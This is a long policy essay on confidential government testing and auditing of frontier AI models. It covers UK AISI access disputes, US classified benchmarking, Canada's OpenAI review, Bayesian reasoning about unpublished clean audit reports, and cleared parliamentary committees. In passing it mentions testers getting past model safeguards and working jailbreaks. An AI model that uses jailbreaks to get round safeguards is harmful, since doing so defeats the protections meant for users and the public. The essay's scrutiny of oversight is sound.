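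Officially, even the list of models under test is confidential. After Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to its Gemini 3 model, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. Ministers have been more open when the news was good. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the government announces some access and otherwise declines to comment, the public can't tell whether silence means that AISI tested a model in secret or didn't test it.

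### The models AISI did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) the model beforehand, although similar American organisations had it. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told the chair of a Commons committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

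On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Politico relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied to questions when ITPro published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had tested Astra a few weeks earlier, which suggests that any such policy requires American tests to come first but still allows British ones.

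By mid-October AISI had at least some of its access back. Narayan announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though The Indian Express noted that he didn't name all of them. He added that anyone reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI is in that position, because its access depends on the developers and, if Politico is right, on a foreign government, and neither has to explain a refusal to the British public.

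### The letter of 29 November

The AI Security Institute (2026) briefed Prime Minister Burnham on the growing risks of AI in a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. Burnham cited the letter before senior MPs the next day, and the government put it on its website that afternoon. He had asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes AISI's view that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". AISI also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course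 AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

In its statement about safety methods, AISI said that evidence was missing, and did not claim that the methods will fail. The statement still carries more weight than it would from an academic with no special access, because AISI tests models before release and talks to developers every day. If good evidence existed, AISI would be among the first outsiders to see it. This reasoning is weaker if developers have evidence they haven't shown AISI, which outsiders can't rule out when access is voluntary. A four-page document also can't include the test records behind the judgement, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

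The letter became public because one politician, Burnham, wanted it to. He is seeking an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the letter supports his case. The public cannot know whether AISI has sent ministers other letters that would have been less useful to them if published.

### The classified benchmark in the United States

The American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. It was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre had already worked with OpenAI, but President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on the hacking abilities of AI models gave the main decision to an intelligence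 agency.

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking ability. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

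The order makes the process classified. It doesn't specify a threshold or the factors that go into one, and it doesn't require officials to publish either. Officials are to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they can choose which researchers see the assessments and how much of them. The order also doesn't require anyone to tell the public that a model has crossed the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, raised the same questions about the threshold and publication, and argued that confidence in the process would depend on the balance between transparency, congressional oversight and national security.

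The order also required a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The company and the government choose those partners together. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms protect the company's information. The company could waive those terms, but it couldn't declassify the government's assessment, even if the assessment was favorable.

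Trump's order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that the framework could still become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. The firm advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

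The federal government also has powers outside this framework. In June it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to both. According to Anthropic, the government had lifted them by 30 June. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model will remember the controls, so a request from the US government is harder to refuse than one from AISI.

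The benchmark is also an evaluation rather than an audit, so even published scores wouldn't show whether a developer follows its own safety policy.

### Canada's review of OpenAI

The Canadian review comes closer to an audit of how a company is run. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. The shooter had got round the ban with a second account. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive in March. The government then announced that Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine the company's model and advise his office.

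Solomon said that OpenAI's technology had flagged the case and that human assessors had chosen not to report it to the police. To find out why, a reviewer would need to read the company's written rules on when to call the police and the record of this decision, and talk to the people who made it.

On 10 April Solomon said that the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, and he promised that "we will get accountability", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). On 30 April he said that the institute was still working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI", and he indicated that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. He described the institute as "probably a little beyond negotiating the info" in Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on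 Tumbler Ridge*, a Canadian Press story.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. For 20 days, anyone who believed the first would have thought the review was much further along than it was. No terms for the review had been published, so the public could not check the first statement, and learned otherwise only because Solomon himself gave a different account. An official's claim that reviewers have full access also needs to be verified.

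Neither account of Solomon's remarks mentions a promise to publish the institute's report or a recipient outside government. Solomon said he wanted the information because the government had to "first see what's in there before we can regulate". The government therefore depends on OpenAI to learn what a law should cover, and OpenAI could influence the law by choosing what to show.

### Why governments work in private

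Ministers defend private testing mainly as a way to find risks early. The minister who told the Lords about Mythos and Fable said AISI had used its access to identify risks in advance. In the month AISI tested Mythos, two other ministers warned business leaders that new models were becoming capable of finding weaknesses that only rare experts could find before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). Businesses can start repairing their systems sooner if the government sees such a model before criminals do.

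The easiest argument for confidentiality to accept is that it gives developers time to fix flaws. If AISI published a working jailbreak the day it found it, attackers could use it before the developer had a fix. Davies says companies work with his team to strengthen their systems, and AISI's figures show that at least some systems have become much harder to break.

Confidentiality plausibly makes developers more candid. A developer that expects its faults to be made public has reason to show testers only what it must. If the testers are discreet, it can share an unfinished model or admit that a safeguard isn't working. This is difficult to test because outsiders don't see these exchanges and can't judge how often they happen. Unlike most private assessors, state testers can also work with intelligence agencies, as AISI does, and compare what a model can do with what hostile groups are trying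 to do.

Most of these reasons apply for a limited time or to particular details. For example, once a developer has fixed a flaw, the need for quick repair no longer explains why AISI keeps the company's name out of its report.

### What a reviewer without powers can do

AISI can tell a developer, and ministers, that its safeguards are weak, but it can't make the developer delay a release. The Trends Report covers models that developers had released by October 2025, and AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though perhaps none of those releases should have been delayed.

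An MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment. The Commons Business and Trade Committee now wants a regulator with power to require verification. Its chair, Byrne (2026), complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a July request to meet AISI was not confirmed until September.

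A reviewer that needs to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful, as METR admitted about its own work. The evidence on AISI is mixed. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, and seven weeks later AISI published the paper on Mythos 5, which suggests it wasn't afraid of losing the developer's goodwill. But it left companies' names out of the comparison that would have embarrassed some of them most. AISI said its aim was to show trends, and outsiders can't tell whether keeping the companies' goodwill was also a reason. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests.

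Voluntary access is weakest when a developer expects a bad result. The company can decline the test, and under the policy of no running commentary, the government wouldn't normally announce the refusal. The public first learned of September's gaps from newspapers. AISI could fix part of this without publishing any results. When a developer releases a major model, AISI could state that day whether it had tested the model beforehand, for how long, and whether the developer had refused it access.

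## How much should a clean report that nobody can read change your mind?

Suppose a developer tells the public only that an outside auditor found no serious flaw. Readers can't check this claim against the report, but they can work out how much it should change their minds by using Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating a belief on new evidence. The rule needs three numbers: how likely a serious flaw seemed beforehand, how often a developer without one gets a clean report, and how often a developer with one does. AI audits have no track record from which to estimate these numbers, so the ones below are invented.

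### A worked example

Marlow, the imaginary developer, claims that no single employee can copy its best model. Before the audit, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that Marlow's security has a serious flaw. If it has no serious flaw, the auditor gives it a clean report 90% of the time and raises a false alarm the other 10%. If it does have one, the auditor finds it 80% of the time. We assume for now that the auditor reports everything it finds.

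It helps to imagine 1,000 developers like Marlow, 300 with a flaw and 700 without.

- Of the 700 sound developers, 90% get a clean report, which makes 630.
- Of the 300 flawed ones, the auditor misses 20%, so 60 get a clean report.
- That makes 690 clean reports, and 60 of them belong to flawed developers. 60 divided by 690 is about 9%.

In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(flaw | clean) = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.09

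The outsider's estimate should fall from 30% to 9%, which is a large change for one sentence about a document they haven't seen. That change depends on the auditor reporting what it finds.

Suppose the auditor hides 60% of the flaws it finds, perhaps because it hopes Marlow will hire it again. It still finds 240 of the 300, but it hides 144 of them. Including the 60 it missed, 204 flawed developers get clean reports. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is then 204 out of 834, or 24%, so the public learns very little from the report.

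An overseer who reads the full reports might expose half of those hidden findings. Then 72 stay hidden, 132 flawed developers keep their clean reports, and the figure falls to 17%.

In the final case, the auditor is honest again but has narrower access, so it finds only 40% of flaws and reports all of those. It also misses 180 flawed developers, so 22% of its 810 clean reports go to developers with flaws.

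| Auditor | Flawed developers with a clean report | Sound developers with a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80%, reports all | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| Finds 80%, hides 60% of those | 204 | 630 | 24% |
| The same, but an overseer exposes half of what it hides | 132 | 630 | 17% |
| Finds 40%, reports all | 180 | 630 | 22% |
| Finds 40%, hides 60% of those | 252 | 630 | 29% |

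### An overseer can't expose what the auditor missed

An honest auditor with narrow access leaves the public almost as badly informed as an auditor with wide access who hides most of what they find (22% against 24%). But the two problems need different remedies. An overseer who exposed every hidden finding would bring the 24% down to 9%. In the last row of the table, the same overseer could only bring 29% down to 22%, because the auditor never saw the other flaws.

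So an overseer can fix suppression but not poor detection. If readers believe the auditor had full access when it saw only two folders and met one manager, they will settle on 9% when they should be at 22%. The overseer can correct that mistake by disclosing the limits of the auditor's access, even though disclosure won't uncover any more flaws.

In every row, how much a clean report should change your mind depends on the ratio of how often flawed developers get one to how often sound developers do. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses this ratio to define what counts as news. If a signal is equally likely whatever the truth, it is neutral and should change nobody's mind. In the last row, 84% of flawed developers and 90% of sound ones get a clean report, so the report is nearly neutral.

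### Which assumptions drive the numbers

The reader's starting belief matters a great deal. With the honest, thorough auditor in the first row, someone who started at 10% ends at about 2%, and someone who started at 60% ends at 25%. Their final estimates of the risk differ about tenfold, even though they trust the auditor equally and read the same sentence.

The rate of false alarms makes little difference to these estimates. The 9% would become 8% if sound developers always got clean reports, and 11% if they got them only 70% of the time. An auditor that suppresses real findings would presumably suppress some false alarms too, but applying the same 60% to both only lowers the 24% to 23%.

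The detection rate is the main concern. If an auditor found 95% of flaws and reported them all, a clean report would leave only a 2% chance of a flaw. The example also treats the detection rate as a fixed property of the auditor, which makes a clean report look more reassuring than it should. A company with something to hide may steer the auditor away from it, so detection is probably worst at the developers that outsiders have most reason to fear.

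The 60% suppression rate is also a guess, and field evidence from other industries is a better guide to how honest auditors are when the client pays them. The arithmetic shows what a careful reader should believe, but people may react to secrecy differently.

### Announcing only the good report

A developer can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Marlow can commission three independent audits in private and announce only a clean one. If Marlow is flawed, it fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so it has at least one clean report to announce about 49% of the time. If Marlow is sound, it almost always has one (99.9%). Out of 1,000 developers, about 146 flawed ones and 699 sound ones can announce a clean report, so the chance that a developer making the announcement is flawed is 17%, compared with 9% with a single audit.

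An overseer who read only the announced report would find nothing wrong with it. But if the other two audits had both found a flaw, a reader who saw all three results would put the chance of a flaw at 86%.

If all three auditors work from the same documents, they will tend to miss the same things, so the extra audits give a flawed Marlow fewer extra chances of a clean report. For the same reason, three clean reports from such auditors are much less reassuring than they seem.

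Milgrom analysed a similar problem, in which a salesman has a number of facts about his product but the buyer can take in only a few. In equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the salesman reports the most flattering few. The buyer isn't fooled, because he knows how many facts there were and assumes that the missing ones are no better than the worst one he heard. A reader can reason the same way and arrive at 17%, but only if he knows that Marlow commissioned three audits. Milgrom suggested that the number of facts could be made unverifiable but didn't explore that case, which is the one confidential audits create.

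No AI developer is publicly known to have shopped for a verdict in this way. But one could, since some of OpenAI's contracts with testers have treated both the tester's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. An easier step would be for auditors to announce each engagement on the day they sign the contract, before anyone knows the result.

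### When silence is bad news

If everyone knew which developers had been audited, a developer's silence would be evidence of a flaw. In the first row of the table, 310 of the 1,000 developers don't get a clean report, and 240 of those 310 have a flaw. So if Marlow is known to have had an audit and announces nothing, the chance that it has a flaw is 77%, assuming that developers with clean reports always announce them.

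Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but can be vague. If he says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. A seller who foresees this states the true number. Economists call this unravelling. The best sellers disclose their quality so that buyers don't assume they are average. This lowers the average quality of the sellers who stay silent, which gives the best of those a reason to disclose too, until only the worst have no reason to.

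On this theory, the public could get developers to publish their audits without a law, just by assuming the worst about any that didn't. But the theory depends on conditions that AI audits mostly don't meet.

Grossman assumed that anyone could easily check the seller's statement after the sale, as a buyer can by counting apples. He said a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world doesn't qualify, because it isn't detailed enough to verify. The statement "Independent experts have confirmed that our models are secure" isn't detailed enough either. Where buyers can't check quality, Grossman proposed a warranty against something they can see, such as a car breaking down. A warranty works less well for a theft of model files, which might never be discovered, or for a model that misbehaves inside the company.

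Milgrom's version of the argument depends on an even stronger condition, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which nobody outside a developer can do.

Buyers must also be sure that the seller has something to disclose. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) traces this point to the economist Ronald Dye, who showed in 1985 that sellers with bad evidence can hide among those who have none. Using the Marlow numbers, suppose half of all developers have an audit, whether or not they have a flaw, and outsiders can't tell which half. Silence then raises the chance of a flaw from 30% to 41%, not 77%. If only one developer in ten has an audit, silence raises it to 32%, so a flawed developer reveals almost nothing by keeping quiet. The public is in a similar position with AISI, because the British government refuses to say which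 models it can access.

Disclosure must also cost the seller little, as Asseyer and Weksler note in their account of a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia. When it is costly, sellers with middling results stay silent along with those with bad results. Disclosure may harm an AI developer because a detailed security audit can help a thief, so even a sound company may have a legitimate reason to say little.

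Finally, Grossman's buyers punish silence by paying less, but the people at risk from a stolen model may not be customers. And someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails has little reason to cancel the subscription because of an unpublished audit. Silence about a known audit should still count against a developer, even though the developer may not feel enough pressure to publish the results.

### Why a certifier may reveal very little

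We have so far assumed that the developer decides what the public hears. But a certifier, a body that examines a product and issues a verdict on it, may have its own reasons to say little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier's best policy is to reveal only whether quality passes some minimal standard, and that it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

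A hypothetical market shows why. Suppose goods are worth anything from $0 to $100, every value is equally common, and buyers treat an uncertified good as worthless. If a certificate reveals only that the seller bought it, buyers will value a certified good at the average, $50, and every seller will pay almost $50 for a certificate. If the certifier published exact values instead, the owner of a $20 good would pay no more than $20. The most profitable fee would still be $50, but only half of the sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn about half as much.

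In Lizzeri's model, sellers know their own quality and a monopoly certifier seeks profit. These assumptions don't fit today's AI reviews well. A developer may not know whether its AI system has a hidden flaw, several groups do the reviewing, and Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot. Lizzeri's model is more useful as a warning about a future in which one firm sells a safety mark that every developer needs.

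Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn. But if developers can commission audits in secret, competition also gives them more chances to get a clean report. More auditors would help most if the public could see which auditors each developer had hired.

Asseyer and Weksler assume that the seller doesn't yet know the quality of the good and that buyers can't see whether the seller paid for certification. Both assumptions fit voluntary AI audits better. In their model, a monopoly certifier that maximises profit chooses a precise test and sets a fee that only some sellers pay. Sellers who get bad results can then pass as sellers who were never tested. A regulator can inform the public better with a coarser test that groups the weak results together. The certifier then finds it profitable to sell to everyone, so buyers again have reason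 to suspect a seller who shows no certificate.

The paper's examples are American municipal bonds, only about half of which carry a finely graded credit rating, and dishwashers, where the much cruder Energy Star label covers 96% of the US market. For AI, this suggests that people might learn more from a simple public verdict on every developer than from a thorough audit that only confident developers buy. But the model assumes that the certificate is always truthful, and it measures how much buyers learn, not how safe anyone is.

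Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) observe in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests consumer products, typically keep the exact results confidential. A pass mark without details is therefore not in itself a sign that someone has hidden a finding. Readers still need to know how demanding the test was and which companies took it.

### When the auditor and the developer collude

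In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole set out the standard account of why a supervisor would suppress evidence. His model has a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent is and sometimes learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof and claim to have learned nothing. If the proof would cost the agent money, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the agent would pay to hide it.

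In the terms of Tirole's model, the public is the principal in an AI audit, the developer is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. The supervisor would report "nothing came to our attention", the standard wording of limited assurance, whether it had found nothing or had agreed to keep quiet about what it found.

The bribe can be access to the developer's next model instead of money. Tirole assumed that both sides keep a secret bargain once they make it. No court would enforce such a bargain, but the developer can, by not inviting back an auditor who breaks it.

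The remedy fits badly because the developer, rather than the public, writes the contract. And if pay never depends on results, as OpenAI says of its testers, an auditor earns nothing extra for finding a flaw. But the model leaves out reputation and conviction. If other developers, governments or journalists catch an auditor hiding a flaw, that auditor may never work again, and many people in this field took the job because they worry about AI. METR's public report on four leading companies doesn't seem like the work of a captured supervisor.

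*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a kind of collusion that is harder to catch. The agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look, rather than paying it to misreport what it found. In the Marlow example, the usual kind of collusion is suppression, and this kind produces poor detection. An overseer can expose suppression by comparing the full report with the public summary, but the comparison won't expose an agreement not to look, because the two documents will match.

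An auditor with no corrupt intent can be as likely to miss problems as a corrupt one if it accepts a narrow scope in order to gain access. An overseer should therefore examine what the auditor asked to see as well as what it wrote.

### What a clean report leaves open

The choice of what to examine can shape the verdict even when the auditor and the summary are honest. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report the result truthfully but can choose how to investigate. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent. Her reasoning is sound,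 because each defendant she convicts is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

A developer that negotiates the scope of its own audit has some of the prosecutor's power, because it can favour questions likely to produce an acceptable answer. The judge at least knew how the investigation worked, but the public often doesn't know what a confidential audit covered. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. The 9% for Marlow concerns one claim about copying a model, so it has no bearing on whether Marlow monitors its agents.

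The 9% figure also applies only at a particular time. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those conditions fails. Suppose that if Marlow has no serious flaw, it has a 5% chance of developing one each month, and that nobody repairs old flaws. The probability of a serious flaw then rises from 9% to 29% in five months, which is almost back to the reader's starting estimate.

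Auditors have no agreed standard for a clean report. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to fill part of this gap. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Only at the highest level could they rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. So a clean report today doesn't rule out that the developer deceived its auditor.

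Levels of assurance don't settle what counts as a flaw, either. If two engineers acting together could copy Marlow's model, one auditor might call that a serious flaw, while another might consider it an acceptable risk. Marlow could hire the second auditor, hide nothing from it, and truthfully announce that the auditor had found no serious flaw.

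## Can a legislature check secret reports on the public's behalf?

The overseer in the Marlow example read the auditor's full reports and exposed half of what the auditor had hidden. Several countries already have a cleared committee for this kind of work, a small group of legislators who may read classified material and then report to everyone else. So far, these committees have mostly overseen intelligence agencies. They have embarrassed governments more than once, but the government they oversee often controls what they can read and when they can publish. In Britain, the one committee that regularly reads secret material doesn't list AISI among the bodies it oversees.

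### How Britain's cleared committee works

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has overseen Britain's intelligence agencies since 1994, according to the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee*. Its current powers come from the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. The Prime Minister nominates its nine members after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and the Commons and the Lords each appoint their own members from those nominees. Parliament can therefore reject a nominee but can't appoint anyone the Prime Minister hasn't nominated. Ministers can't serve, and the members choose their own chair.

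The Act lets the committee oversee MI5, MI6 and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ. The committee can oversee other government work on intelligence or security only if it and the Prime Minister list that work in a memorandum of understanding, which they must publish. It can examine a particular operation if the Prime Minister agrees that the operation is over and is of significant national interest. Otherwise, it can do so only if the Prime Minister asks it to, or if an agency or department volunteers the information.

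Only a Secretary of State, a senior cabinet minister, can refuse the committee's requests for information. Before 2013 agency heads could refuse too, according to the government's explanatory notes on Part 1 of the Act. A schedule to the Act sets out two grounds for refusal. The minister can withhold sensitive material, such as the identity of a source, in the interests of national security. The minister can also withhold anything he or she would properly refuse to give an ordinary select committee, which is a much vaguer test. The committee can complain about a refusal but can't overrule it.

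The committee hears evidence in private and writes a report. The Intelligence and Security Committee describes what happens next:

1. The intelligence bodies check the facts. They can't change opinions or conclusions.
2. They ask the committee to remove passages, and must show what harm each passage would do. The committee decides, and marks every cut with three asterisks.
3. If the head of an organisation still believes that a passage would do serious damage, he or she has to come and argue the case before the committee.
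4. The Prime Minister reads the report and, after consulting the committee, can make it leave out anything he considers harmful to the work of the agencies.

Every report the Intelligence and Security Committee publishes must state whether anything was cut because of the Prime Minister's decision. The Act doesn't require the committee to explain whether the missing material affects its conclusions, something Apollo Research may do under its agreement with OpenAI. But readers can see where the cuts are. In an older description of its methods, the committee said the published report is the classified one with visible redactions. It also sends the Prime Minister some reports that are entirely confidential.

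The law sets no deadline for the Prime Minister's answer. By convention, the Intelligence and Security Committee asks for one within ten days, and it did so on 27 March 2025, when it announced that it had sent him a report on Iran (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The public received that report in July. The committee estimates that printing and other preparations take about three weeks, which explains only part of the wait.

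### The American and Canadian versions

Each chamber of the US Congress has an intelligence committee. The chamber's leaders choose the members, so the president has no say. Federal law requires the executive to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", and both can issue subpoenas. If the president objects to releasing a secret, Senate rules let the full Senate vote to publish it anyway.

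Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), created in 2017, is closer to the British model. The prime minister recommends its members and can order it to remove passages from a report. Ministers can refuse it some operational information if they give reasons. Members hold security clearances and give up the parliamentary immunity that would otherwise protect them if they revealed a secret in a speech.

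### The Russia report

In 2019 the ISC finished a report on Russian activity in Britain and sent it to Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, on 17 October. Johnson still hadn't cleared it for publication when Parliament dissolved on 6 November for a general election. Dominic Grieve, who chaired the committee, said that the intelligence agencies had already agreed the text and that he knew of no good reason for the delay. Downing Street replied that clearing a report usually took longer.

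Johnson cleared the report on 13 December, the day after he won the election. But the committee had lapsed with the old Parliament, and only a new committee could publish the report. That committee first met in July 2020 and published it on 21 July, nine months after Johnson received it. By delaying clearance, Johnson had kept a report about foreign interference from voters during an election without needing to censor it.

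The same gap followed the July 2024 election, when the committee had no chair until 18 December. A confidential report on an AI developer could lose most of its value during a five-month delay.

The report shows what a cleared committee can add. The committee asked MI5 about possible Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and MI5 first replied with six lines of text. The committee reported that it had seen no assessment of such interference made after the vote, and asked the government to produce one and publish a summary. The government answered that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and that an assessment was unnecessary.

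Without the committee, the public would have heard only the second half of that exchange, which sounds like a clean report. The committee couldn't supply the missing evidence, but it could tell people that the government hadn't looked very hard. Readers need to know that to decide how much weight to give a finding of "no evidence".

### The CIA study

The US Senate's intelligence committee ran a far larger inquiry into the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001. Its staff started in 2009, reviewed more than six million pages of records and wrote a study of more than 6,700 pages. The committee approved the study in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages two years later, but the full text is still secret.

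The committee concluded that the CIA's harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the agency had given the White House, Congress and the press inaccurate information about them. No outsider could have established this from public records.

Much of the two-year delay came from arguments over the text. The committee could have asked the full Senate to publish the summary without the president's consent, but it sent it to the White House for declassification. The CIA, the agency under investigation, then played a leading part in deciding what to black out. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, held up publication because the first redactions removed facts that supported the findings. During the same dispute, the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computer files belonging to the committee's investigators.

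Readers of the summary couldn't settle the main disagreement. The CIA published a reply admitting some mistakes but maintaining that the programme had produced valuable intelligence. Republican members published a dissent, objecting among other things that the investigators hadn't interviewed CIA officers. The summary has thousands of footnotes, most of them to records the public can't read. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the full study belongs to Congress and so falls outside the Freedom of Information Act.

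Still, the public received a long, detailed account and two rebuttals from people who had read the same evidence. Readers can learn a good deal from the points on which all three agree, for example that the CIA ran parts of the programme badly at the start.

### Canada's unnamed parliamentarians

In June 2024 the Canadian government published a redacted version of NSICOP's special report on foreign interference. Without naming anyone, the committee wrote that some parliamentarians were, in the words of the intelligence services, "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to interfere in Canadian politics.

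The leaders of two opposition parties read the unredacted text. Elizabeth May of the Greens was relieved and said she had found no list of disloyal members of parliament. Jagmeet Singh of the New Democrats was more alarmed than he had been before reading it. Canadians had no way to choose between the two accounts except by party or temperament.

Marie-Josée Hogue, the judge leading a public inquiry into foreign interference, then examined the intelligence behind the report. In January 2025 she concluded that some politicians had behaved in worrying or naive ways, but that she had seen no evidence of traitors in Parliament. She found the situation less clear-cut than the committee had suggested.

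The committee had the intelligence and was free to describe it, but it overstated what the intelligence showed. This failure wasn't caused by a prime minister holding back the report or an agency redacting it. Even when a cleared committee can read the secret material, the public still has to trust the committee's judgement. Hogue's reading is easier to trust because she held public hearings and heard from many of the people concerned, but much of her evidence is secret too.

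A committee that read AISI's unpublished tests could make the same kind of mistake. If it announced that "some developers" had been reckless with their safeguards, every developer would be under suspicion without any of them being able to answer the accusation.

### Who can read AISI's secret work?

The ISC is the only committee of Parliament with regular access to sensitive classified material, according to its memorandum of understanding, which it quoted in a complaint about its own position (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). AISI was not among the eight bodies the ISC listed in November 2025 as those it oversees: the three agencies, Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force, two units in the Cabinet Office and one in the Home Office.

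The committee could probably see some of AISI's work indirectly, because it oversees the intelligence agencies that AISI works with. For example, it would see what GCHQ did with a test result, but it would have no right to ask AISI which models it had tested or which companies had refused it access.

AISI is an example of a wider problem the committee has raised. Ministers have moved security work into ordinary policy departments without adding those departments to the memorandum. The committee regards this as a breach of a 2013 undertaking that it would oversee substantively all of central government's intelligence and security activities.

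Adding AISI would be easy, because the Prime Minister and the committee can change the memorandum by agreement, without a new law. It is less clear whether the committee could then do the work. In a public letter, its chair, Lord Beamish, accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the safeguards around the committee's independence. He blamed the Cabinet Office's control of the committee's staff and resources, according to The Record's *British intelligence facing ‘oversight crisis’ from government interference*. The minister for AI now sits partly in the Cabinet Office, so the department that controls the committee's staff would also have a stake in the committee's findings. In its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), the Intelligence and Security Committee welcomed the "first signs of action" on these complaints.

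A bigger limitation is that the ISC oversees the government, not companies. If OpenAI holds an unredacted report by Apollo Research under a private contract, no change to the memorandum would give the committee access to it. The government would first have to obtain the report, which would require the sort of law that another committee has proposed.

### What the Commons business committee proposed

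The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is an ordinary select committee. It meets in public and has no special access to secrets. In *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November 2026, it calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

Under its plan, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law, developers of high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". Any material change to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. The regulator could pause high-risk training and block a release.

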